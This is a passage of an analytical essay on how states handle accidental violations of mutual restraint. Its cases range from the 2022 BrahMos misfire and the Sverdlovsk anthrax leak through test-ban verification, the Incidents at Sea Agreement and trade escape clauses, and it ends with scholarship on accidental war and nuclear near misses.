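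On 23 August the Indian air force announced the dismissal of three officers. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports that an air force inquiry found they had departed from standard procedures, and ThePrint's *3 IAF officers sacked for accidental firing of BrahMos missile* (2022) adds that they included a commanding officer of the BrahMos unit. India had first blamed a malfunction, but it now blamed human error. Both explanations could be true, since a human mistake can make equipment misfire, but the change suggests that in March India either didn't yet know what had happened or wasn't being candid.

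Ending three careers is a stronger signal than expressing regret because it does more harm, and it gave the officers a reason to speak up if they had been following orders. But the officers suffered most of that harm, and the inquiry was India's own, so Pakistan had to take its findings on trust. The dismissals also came more than five months after the launch, too late to affect Pakistan's decision about this missile, though they might influence how it interprets another stray one.

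### A doubtful excuse over the Black Sea

Unlike Pakistan, Britain publicly accepted an explanation that it may have had good reason to doubt. On 29 September 2022, during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, two Russian Su-27 fighters shadowed an unarmed British surveillance aircraft in international airspace over the Black Sea. One of the fighters released a missile during the encounter, which lasted about 90 minutes.

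The British defence secretary, Ben Wallace (2022), told the House of Commons about the incident three weeks later in his *2022 Statement on the Situation in Ukraine*. He had written to his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, and suspended the patrols until Russia replied. The Russian defence ministry answered on 10 October that it had investigated and found a technical malfunction. Wallace accepted this, saying "Our analysis would concur it was a malfunction," according to Newsio's *Russian jet released missile near RAF aircraft during patrol over Black Sea* (2022). He called the encounter potentially dangerous but said Britain did not consider it a deliberate escalation.

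The word "released" was conveniently vague. The War Zone's *Russian Su-27 Released Missile During Intercept Of British RC-135 Spy Plane* noted at the time that the word could mean either that the pilot had fired the missile or that the missile had come loose and fallen.

A year later, three senior Western defence sources gave a different account in the BBC's *Rogue Russian pilot tried to shoot down RAF aircraft in 2022* (2023). They said the pilot had fired two missiles because he believed he had permission, and that the first had missed the aircraft rather than malfunctioning. Their evidence was Russian radio traffic that the British aircraft had intercepted. According to an Associated Press report in the South China Morning Post's *Russian pilot tried to shoot down British air force plane, report says* (2023), the pilot had acted on an ambiguous command from a ground station, and a second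 Russian pilot had tried to stop him.

The sources were anonymous, so their account warrants some caution. But the aircraft was there to intercept communications, and its crew could have listened to the exchange as it happened. If the account is right, British officials probably had the recordings well before Wallace spoke. Analysts may not yet have made sense of them, though three weeks seems a long time for an incident that might have killed as many as 30 people.

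Even on the BBC's account, the violation was accidental in the sense that matters most for restraint. A pilot misunderstood an order, and nothing in the account suggests that Russia's leaders wanted to shoot down a British aircraft. Russia's explanation that a malfunction was the cause would then be false, although the leadership still hadn't intended an attack. Britain could privately reject that explanation and still reasonably conclude that it wasn't under attack.

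Accepting the story in public had other advantages. If Wallace had told Parliament that a Russian pilot had tried to kill a British crew, he would have faced demands for a response that might have led to fighting between two nuclear powers. In *Secret Wars*, the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rivals often keep quiet about covert interventions in each other's wars, partly because publicity would strengthen hawks at home and make it harder for leaders to hold back. British commanders similarly preferred to overlook Japan's use of gas in China in 1942. In Wallace's case, London may also have wanted to hide how much it could hear, so preserving restraint isn't the only possible motive.

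A state that accepts a doubtful excuse risks encouraging false ones. Russia gave up very little by sending a letter about its own investigation, and it may have learned that such a letter is enough. If victims routinely accept explanations that are this easy to give, cheats will start to offer them too. A government can limit the damage by being stricter in private, for example by telling the offender what it knows and what it will do next time. It is unclear whether Britain sent Moscow such a message. Britain could be lenient because neither missile had hit anything.

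### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union and the United States both signed, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows research on defences against them. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a Soviet military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk, and killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) cites later information from people in the Soviet programme that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent.

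The leak was an accident, but the Soviet government hid it because a truthful account would have exposed a weapons programme that deliberately broke the convention. Rumours reached a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany in October 1979. When American analysts went back over satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring, they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound and learned that the defence minister had visited the city.

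In March 1980 the Soviet news agency TASS attributed the deaths to tainted meat and accused Washington of trying to spur the arms race. The State Department wanted confidential talks between medical, public health and veterinary specialists from the two countries. Soviet officials kept blaming the meat and would not let investigators visit the city, which was closed to foreigners.

A refusal like this is weaker evidence of a violation when the state is also secretive about its legal sites, as the Soviet Union was about military sites of every kind. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a laboratory is illegal, and expects a state with an illegal laboratory to refuse an inspection 95 per cent of the time. If a state with a legal laboratory would refuse only 20 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the chance that the laboratory is illegal to 83 per cent. If the Soviet Union would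 have refused 60 per cent of the time with a legal laboratory, a refusal raises the chance only to 61 per cent.

The false story was also believable because anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and veterinarians had reported sick animals before doctors reported human deaths. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, examined the American evidence at the CIA's request and doubted it. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal. They attributed all of them to contaminated animals or meat. Meselson found their account "completely plausible", and the next year he testified to the Senate that the evidence supported it.

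A government that makes a weak accusation may find that fewer people believe a stronger one. In the 1980s, American officials accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that later proved unsubstantiated. Wampler and Blanton think this probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about the anthrax claims, which came from the same intelligence agencies.

The cover story lasted until the Soviet state collapsed. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, told President George Bush that an accident at a biological warfare installation had caused the outbreak. That June Meselson finally led a team to the city. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. The team instead reconstructed the outbreak from a list of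 the dead that the government had used to compensate families, the names on gravestones, interviews with relatives and survivors, and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies.

They then mapped where 66 of the victims had probably been during the day in the first week of April. They placed 57 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Five people who neither lived nor regularly worked in the area had attended reserve classes that started on Monday 2 April at an army base inside the strip. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

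Weather records from the city's airport, which the team obtained from an archive in Colorado, showed that the wind blew along that line from 4 am to 7 pm on 2 April but hardly ever during the rest of the month. Tainted meat could not explain this pattern. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores had escaped from the military facility on 2 April.

Access to the site settled a question that more than a decade of official statements had not, but it did not settle how much anthrax had escaped or whether the work there was defensive. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount compatible with defensive research. American intelligence analysts thought it must have been pounds, and Ken Alibek, a defector from the Soviet programme, said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Not everyone in Moscow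 accepted a military explanation either. In 1998 a Russian general responsible for biological defence told an interviewer that professionals laughed at the newspaper stories.

The illegal work continued after the leak. Yeltsin said that the head of the KGB had then told the defence minister to scrap the production facilities, but that the laboratories had moved elsewhere. The Soviet Union built a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Its strain was three times as lethal as the one from Sverdlovsk. American officials learned the full extent of the plant only when they visited it in 1995.

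The convention nevertheless stayed in force. The Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of breaking it, but the United States neither withdrew nor resumed making biological weapons. Only the United States had been holding back, and its restraint probably never depended much on Soviet compliance, because President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme before the convention existed. The accident therefore tested reciprocity less than it might seem.

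## Which treaty rules have absorbed accidents?

Governments that expect accidents can agree beforehand how to treat them. The United States and the Soviet Union did so for nuclear tests that turned out larger than planned and for warships that came too close to each other. Trade negotiators went further and gave governments a lawful way to break a promise on purpose. Cheats can exploit each arrangement, though usually less than its critics feared.

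### One or two mistakes a year

In July 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Designers can't predict a weapon's yield exactly, so a test planned to stay just under the limit may exceed it. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet side had suggested an understanding about "mistakes" that spring.

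The two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation. Such breaches would still cause concern, and either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States added that it would review each one to make sure it wasn't part of a general attempt to evade the treaty.

Nobody defined "slight". In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* (1976), Fred Iklé complained that the understanding was "too loose" and would make compliance hard to monitor. He wanted tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Brent Scowcroft kept the loose wording and told the American negotiator not to commit to any permissible size.

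The vagueness was useful because a published margin of, say, 10 per cent could have let designers treat 165 kilotons as the real limit. With no figure, a government that overshot could not be sure the other side would excuse it. But American policy already made some use of the allowance. Scowcroft's memorandum confirmed that the United States would test weapons designed to yield up to 150 kilotons, and a weapon designed for exactly 150 has roughly an even chance of exceeding it. He also asked for measures to reduce the chance of overshooting.

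### Why American monitors saw violations

The allowance was of little use unless each side could tell how large the other's tests were. Seismologists first work out a magnitude from the waves an explosion sends through the Earth, then convert it into a yield. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general form of the conversion:

M = A + B log *q* + bias correction

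Here M is the magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants estimated from explosions of known yield. The United States had derived its constants from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy, whereas the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produces a higher magnitude than an equal one in Nevada, and the bias correction has to remove the difference.

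Because the formula uses the logarithm of the yield, a fixed error in magnitude multiplies the yield estimate by a fixed factor. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons. The same error in magnitude would make a 40-kiloton test look like a 150-kiloton one.

Both countries began observing the limit in 1976, before either had ratified the treaty, and the US Air Force's monitoring centre soon reported Soviet tests well above it. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. President Carter's administration protested privately to Moscow, which rejected the charge. In public, however, Under Secretary of State Philip Habib testified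 at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977) hearings that nobody could be certain about tests near the limit, but that the evidence suggested the Soviet Union had respected it.

President Reagan was less forgiving. In his January 1984 report to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984), he called a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation" while admitting that the evidence was ambiguous. He mentioned the allowance for slight breaches but didn't explain why these tests fell outside it. Yet his administration kept observing the treaty, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, even though it refused to ratify it without better verification.

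*Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed the accusations to a failure to allow properly for geology. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar view in 1988. The *Executive Summary* of its study reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best yield estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. By the same methods, about as many American tests appeared to exceed the limit. All the results were within the scatter expected if both countries were complying.

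Ten overshoots in 14 years is less than one a year, so the allowance might have covered the Soviet tests even if every reading had been right. But the allowance didn't end the argument, because it excused only breaches that both sides acknowledged, and the Soviet Union denied committing any. To improve measurement, the negotiators had required each country to reveal the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area, but only once the treaty was ratified. The two countries didn't exchange this data until June 1988.

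### How much a cheat could have gained

American officials usually described their seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. For a 150-kiloton test, that means 95 per cent of estimates fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been 300, and that illegal tests of 300 to 450 kilotons could matter militarily.

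van der Vink and Paine reply that a government planning to cheat can't choose which way the error goes. A 300-kiloton test has only a 1 in 40 chance of looking like 150 or less, and the same chance of looking like 600 or more. Repeated cheating is even harder to hide. On the same assumptions, a country that carried out ten tests of 200 kilotons would have a 74 per cent chance of producing at least one estimate of 300 or more.

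However, ten legal tests of exactly 150 kilotons would have a 22 per cent chance of producing at least one estimate that high. Better measurement helps a country that obeys the limit most: combining three independent kinds of seismic measurement reduces the uncertainty from a factor of 2 to about 1.5, which lowers that chance to below 1 per cent.

van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan to show that monitoring could work, so he was hardly neutral. But one of the other side's own officials partly bears him out. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post in Reagan's Defence Department, wrote in 1988 that some in the government welcomed the limits of the monitoring method they were promoting. It couldn't help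 to police a complete ban, so time spent on it would put such a ban off. For those officials, the supposed breaches were at least partly a pretext.

Edward Ifft, deputy head of the American negotiating team in 1974, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that, as far as he knows, it is still unclear whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the treaty's limit, by accident or on purpose. He adds that it is also unclear how often the United States exceeded it by accident.

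### The joint measurements of 1988

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests from close range. The American method, CORRTEX, uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the weapon. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. Soviet scientists attended the first of the two tests, in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans measured the second, in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

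American instruments reportedly measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured the planned 140. The chief American negotiator insisted that the yield was clearly below the limit and neither side had a problem with it. The method was supposed to be accurate to within about 30 per cent, so the readings didn't show a breach. Similar readings from Kazakhstan had led to accusations. This time Soviet scientists had been at the site, and their government had its own measurement and did not want a quarrel.

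The two countries agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. Each side could measure the other's tests on site if they had a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and inspect tests above 35. Ifft writes that the Soviets monitored two American tests before testing stopped in 1992, but the Americans never got to monitor a Soviet one.

A country that wanted to cheat could have used the original allowance to run one or two slightly oversized tests a year. It would have gained little, because both countries had spent the two years before the limit took effect testing their larger designs. Even Reagan's officials objected mainly to the quality of the measurements, which would have been just as poor without the allowance.

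### Radioactive debris across borders

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It also banned underground explosions that caused "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible, according to the text reprinted by Salem Press. The rule set no minimum amount of debris and made no exception for accidents. Underground tests sometimes leak, or vent, through cracks in the rock, so a government could break the rule without meaning to.

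A Soviet explosion vented on 15 January 1965. Four days later the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced that it had detected the debris, in amounts too small to expose people measurably. It added that the State Department had asked Moscow for information. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, then delivered a complaint about an American experiment in which engineers had deliberately run a reactor until it burned itself up. According to the source notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, he said that both events may have been accidents.

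Dobrynin called both events accidents, which offered each government a way to drop its complaint without admitting a violation. The description doesn't fit the reactor, which the engineers had meant to destroy. American officials denied that it had exploded in the sense the treaty meant, but Dobrynin wasn't persuaded.

On 18 December 1970, about three and a half minutes after the American nuclear test Baneberry was detonated, radioactive material began escaping through a crack in the Nevada desert. Keeny (1971) reported in *Memorandum From the Assistant Director of the Science and Technology Bureau* that American monitors traced the material to the Canadian border but found no danger to health. Canada then told Washington orally that it had detected debris, probably from the test, but it made no formal protest and said it did not regard the event as a violation. The Soviet Union also raised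 the matter orally, without claiming to have detected debris.

The Atomic Energy Commission stopped testing in Nevada while it investigated whether unusual geology or an unexpectedly high yield had caused the leak. Three weeks after the test, it hoped to finish by the end of January, but when Keeny wrote, the pause was due to last until at least March. Delaying its weapons programme was a more convincing sign of good faith than an apology, although the commission had plenty of reasons to stop regardless of what Canada or the Soviet Union thought.

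Soviet tests vented far more often. *Telegram 57208 From the Department of State to the Embassies* records that in March 1974 Washington complained about two tests, noted that leaks occurred "year after year" and asked for information. The next January, *Telegram 12344 From the Department of State to the Embassy* raised two more tests and mentioned 17 earlier explosions that Washington had already written about. American diplomats handed over these notes in person and called the leaks inconsistent with the treaty, but they didn't threaten to withdraw or to resume testing in the atmosphere.

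The Soviet replies were not very satisfying. In May 1974 the Soviet government said only that its authorities were taking the necessary measures. Another answer failed to give "adequate reassurance", according to the State Department's *Telegram 133038 From the Department of State to the Embassy*. American officials responded by assuring Moscow that their own government was taking adequate precautions and asking for the same assurance. When they complained about three tests in 1975, the Soviet government denied any violation, according to the State Department's *Telegram 92577 From the Department of State to the Embassy*.

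Quiet diplomacy kept repeated small breaches from threatening the treaty, but it did little to stop them. The Soviet Union could leave its tests poorly sealed and face only awkward meetings. Still, a country had almost nothing to gain from venting on purpose, because a leak doesn't improve a weapon and it gives foreign scientists debris to study. Leniency carries little risk when a violator gains so little from a breach. The trade-off between punishing and forgiving works the same way in the prisoner's dilemma.

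Quiet handling also depended on both governments preferring it. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet N-test attacked* (1987) reports that in March 1987 the State Department publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty because debris from a February test had crossed Soviet borders. The department refused to give details, saying they would reveal how it had gathered the intelligence. The Soviet Union had just resumed testing after a 19-month pause that Reagan had declined to join. Earlier administrations would probably have raised the leak in a private note, but publicizing it now helped the Reagan administration answer Soviet criticism of American testing.

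### A private forum for complaints

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, created a permanent place to raise such complaints, the Standing Consultative Commission. Under Article XIII, American and Soviet representatives would consider compliance questions and ambiguous situations and exchange information voluntarily. They would also deal with unintended interference with the satellites and other equipment each side used to watch the other. They met in private in Geneva at least twice a year, and their work also covered the 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles.

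In 1978 the State Department described the commission's early cases to the Senate. In 1973 American analysts had seen the Soviet Union building silos of a new design and suspected that they were for extra missiles. Soviet representatives said the silos were for launch control, and the United States eventually accepted this after further intelligence supported it. The Soviets complained about large shelters that hid American missile silos from satellites during construction. American officials said the shelters were there to keep out the weather, but later made them smaller.

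In early 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling the old missile launchers it had to remove as it put new missiles on submarines. American officials were about to complain when Soviet representatives admitted that 41 launchers were overdue. They promised to finish by June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement missiles begin sea trials until then. According to the State Department, the Soviet Union kept both promises.

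That is close to contrition in the game-theory sense, because the Soviet Union admitted the delay and gave up the advantage it would have gained from it. The admission was less generous than it looks, since American satellites could count the launchers. But it meant that the United States didn't have to make an accusation and the Soviet Union didn't have to decide whether to deny it.

The commission failed to resolve a dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edges, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland. After the United States discovered it in 1983, Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed such radars anywhere. In a 1984 report, Reagan called the radar almost certainly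 a violation and complained that talks in the commission had not met American concerns.

The commission probably couldn't have settled the matter, because its members could clear up a misunderstanding or arrange a late dismantling but couldn't make a government abandon an expensive radar that its leaders had chosen to put there. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, and his government agreed to take it down. The physicist David Hafemeister considers the radar a clear violation, but not one that would have helped shoot down American missiles.

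Private talks with no deadline give a cheating state time to finish what it is building. The silo question remained open for about four years, during which the Soviet Union could have finished real launchers if its explanation had been false. At Krasnoyarsk, construction continued for years after the first complaints. The United States could risk waiting in both cases because satellites would reveal new missiles or a working defence network long before either changed the strategic balance. Private talks would be much riskier if one side could finish and use a banned system within weeks.

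### Warships at close quarters

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed each other, cut across each other's paths and aimed their guns at each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A captain could easily cause a crisis that neither government wanted, and each navy would then blame the other.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. Ships operating near each other had to stay far enough apart to avoid a collision. They were not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships, fire objects towards them or shine searchlights on their bridges. They also had to signal their intentions and give advance warning of exercises that might endanger others. The Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans preferred to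 leave the distance to captains' judgement.

These rules reduce accidents and make the remaining ones easier to interpret. Before 1972, a gun aimed at a ship's bridge could have been routine harassment or the start of an attack. Once both navies had forbidden it, a captain who saw it had better reason to take it seriously and less reason to worry about everything else. The navies exchanged reports of incidents through their attachés in Washington and Moscow, and their officers met every year to review them. These officers had commanded ships themselves and could admit that a young captain had been reckless without starting a diplomatic dispute.

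Sean Lynn-Jones's *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) describes the results. The US Navy counted more than 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s, but only about 40 potentially dangerous ones in the year to June 1983.

Incidents fell by more than half, but the agreement may not explain the whole drop. The US Navy chose what to count, and the two figures may not use the same definition. A count of incidents also means little unless we know how often the ships met. Soviet officers were gaining experience of the open ocean, which should have made their ships safer to be near. And both navies signed because they already wanted to stop the dangerous manoeuvres, so they might have restrained their captains anyway.

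The agreement probably helped, though nobody can say by how much. Better political relations are a less convincing explanation. They could account for a drop in the mid-1970s, but the figure was still low in 1983, when relations were terrible. The officers had continued to meet each year through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The rules left gaps. They did not cover submerged submarines, and in March 1984 a Soviet one collided with the American aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. They also did not settle who could sail where. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea that were exercising what Washington considered a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters. Because the rules set no minimum distance, a captain could also crowd a rival ship and later claim to have judged the distance safe. But doing so achieved little beyond annoying the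 other side, and the captain's superior might have to explain the manoeuvre at the next annual meeting.

### Paying to break the rules

Trade agreements allow some breaches that are deliberate rather than accidental. Under Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, a government may suspend a promise to keep tariffs low if unforeseen developments cause a surge of imports that seriously injures domestic producers. Countries that lose sales may then withdraw concessions of roughly equal value. Although the government chooses to raise the tariff, the pressure behind that choice is often unexpected, and a government that can break its promise openly has less reason to disguise the breach.

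George Downs and David Rocke argued in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995) that weak punishment in trade agreements can be deliberate. Governments don't know how much pressure their own industries will put on them in future. They will cheat whenever it is convenient if the penalty for a breach is too light, but a penalty that is too heavy may lead a government in serious trouble at home to abandon the agreement, or may itself set off a trade war. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner developed the argument for formal escape clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), concluding that such a clause makes agreements easier to reach and longer-lasting, provided that governments have to give something up to use it.

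A made-up example shows why the size of the penalty for using an escape clause matters. Suppose a government loses 1 unit of political support by keeping a tariff promise in an ordinary year and 12 in a bad year, that one year in ten is bad, and that it would lose 8 by leaving the agreement. Without an escape clause, the government leaves in the first bad year, which comes after ten years on average. With a clause that lets it break the promise for a penalty of 5, it keeps the promise in ordinary years, uses the clause in bad ones and never leaves. It would use the clause every year if the penalty were below 1, and would leave in the first bad year if the penalty were above 8.

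The government's trading partners don't have to find out whether the pressure is real, because a government that was only pretending would pay 5 units to save 1. Paying to use the clause is therefore a costly signal that the pressure is real. If the partners also lose 5 from the breach and receive the payment, it covers their loss.

This arrangement suits tariffs because governments can estimate the harm in money and later reverse the measure, but nobody could sensibly put a monetary value on a week of gas attacks.

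Even for tariffs, the penalty is often too light. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over the trade system in 1995, postpone retaliation for up to three years if imports have risen in absolute terms and the tariff meets the other conditions. The delay encourages governments to use the legal route, but it also lets them protect an industry for a time without penalty. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel under this rule. The WTO's appeal judges ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and Bush lifted them that December as the European Union prepared to retaliate. By then the tariffs had protected American steelmakers for about 21 months, and the United States gave no compensation.

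## How often do accidents actually break restraint?

No one seems to have counted how often accidental violations end mutual restraint. Researchers have mostly studied whether accidents start wars, and many think this almost never happens.

### Do wars start by accident?

In an accidental war, a crisis gets out of control and leads to fighting that nobody decided to start. Quackenbush (2023) points out in *The problem with accidental war* that theories of deterrence and bargaining still assume this can happen, despite the lack of actual cases. The historian Geoffrey Blainey examined nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and found it difficult to name one that was accidental.

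*The Myth of Accidental Wars* (Pottinger and Turpin, 2024) builds on Blainey's work to argue that a military accident can be a pretext for war but not its cause. In 1999 an American warplane mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane. People died in both incidents, but neither created a serious risk of war. Pottinger and Turpin, both former American officials, want Washington to worry less about mishaps and more about deterring China, so two incidents that support their case are a weak test of it.

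The First World War is the usual counterexample. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise, so each day of Russian preparation increased the pressure on Germany to attack. On a popular reading, these timetables forced leaders into a war they were trying to avoid. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examines this claim in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). On 29 July 1914 the German chancellor learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria, and at 3 am he demanded that Austria accept a negotiated solution. Britain was also starting to offer terms. Then Russia ordered general mobilisation, which left no time to negotiate.

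Trachtenberg considers the argument that mobilisation cut diplomacy short "largely correct", but adds that governments had become interested in a settlement only because military preparations had made war look likely. Russian leaders knew their early measures were dangerous and so tried to keep them secret, which sounds more like a gamble than an accident. The political scientist Dale Copeland, who replies to Trachtenberg in the same forum, thinks Germany preferred a continental war, which would make the outbreak even less accidental.

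Trachtenberg, in *History Teaches*, also doubts that the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" was ever a major problem in international politics. This fear is the most obvious way for an accident to start a war, because a government that mistakes a stray missile for the start of an attack may strike first. According to a Carnegie Council essay, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three wars in a century that began with one side striking first because it expected an imminent attack: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. The essay says such wars are uncommon because governments can rarely be sure whether a rival is preparing to attack or to defend itself.

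None of the three wars began with a stray shot. Brands notes in *If America and China Go to War, It Won't Be an Accident* that Egypt's leaders knew they were risking war in 1967 when they moved forces into the Sinai and blockaded an Israeli port. Reiter counts only wars, so calculating a rate would also require knowing how often a government feared an attack and held back. Such cases are probably much more common than the three wars, which would strengthen the sceptics' case.

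### Decisions that follow accidents

Blainey's verdict depends partly on his definition. Some government nearly always decides to fight, so if a decision is enough to rule out an accident, hardly any war can be accidental. Kapitonenko (2026), in *Mistaken and Accidental Wars*, calls the distinction between accidental and deliberate war misleading. Leaders can take a series of reasonable-looking steps, knowing that each makes an unwanted war more likely. For restraint, it is more useful to ask whether a leader would have made the same decision at the same time without the accident.

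Whether a violation counts as accidental can depend heavily on the definition. In September 1931 Japanese army officers captured the Chinese city of Mukden without authorisation from Tokyo, and the army went on to take the rest of Manchuria. Blainey calls this a rare modern exception to the rule that governments control their generals, but says it could hardly be called an accidental war, since the officers meant to do it. But their government hadn't ordered it, so it was an accidental violation of the unauthorised kind until Tokyo decided to keep what the army had taken.

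### War games about a lost aircraft

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg also thinks inadvertent wars are rare. In CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), he argues that leaders often look for ways to calm a crisis, especially when the stakes are high. He cites the American decision not to retaliate after Soviet troops shot down a U.S. spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis.

That case is less reassuring in Lin-Greenberg's earlier account. The Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without authorisation from Moscow, and President Kennedy said that if they fired on more planes, the United States should bomb the anti-aircraft missile sites. Kennedy was willing to overlook one shootdown but perhaps not two, like the patient players in the noisy prisoner's dilemma experiments.

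In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested how much the response depends on the harm done. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to a crisis between two invented countries. In every game, Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over Dakastan, a US ally. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and three that they had lost a crewed aircraft and the four people on board. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

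| Number of teams that... | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommended military strikes** | 0 | 3 |
| **Would send forces to the wreckage** | 1, if easy | 2 |
| **Worried about unwanted escalation** | 4 | 2 |
| **Worried about looking weak** | 3 | 2 |
| **Wanted to punish Katunia** | 0 | 2 |

Lin-Greenberg says seven teams are too few for statistical inference. Still, there are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven, so if the type of aircraft made no difference, there was only about a 3 per cent chance that the three teams choosing strikes would be exactly the three that had lost a crew. He also surveyed 158 American officers, who on average wanted a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot was rescued.

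The shootdown in these games was a hostile act, so the games don't test whether players forgive accidents. They show that people anxious to avoid a war may still cross a limit. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, but they chose targets carefully to keep the fighting contained. One team proposed hitting a single missile site from Dakastan's airspace. Nobody played Katunia, so we don't know how it would have responded.

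Two real incidents from 2015 fit the pattern. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Minor losses may also encourage more incidents. Lin-Greenberg found in another war game that a muted response can make players more willing to shoot down drones. In a talk described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he said that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. If so, the share of incidents that escalate could fall while the total number of escalations stays the same or rises.

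Other war games have escalated. In *How America and China Could Stumble to War*, Allison (2017) describes exercises that often begin with an accident between the two countries, and writes that participants are repeatedly surprised at how easily small incidents lead to large wars. He gives no figures, and the designers of such exercises may well choose scenarios that are likely to escalate. But Lin-Greenberg's games stopped after one response, so they could not show whether a spiral would follow.

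### Near misses with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan collected evidence of accidents involving American nuclear forces. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

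Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. No explosion followed, and the operators found their mistake.

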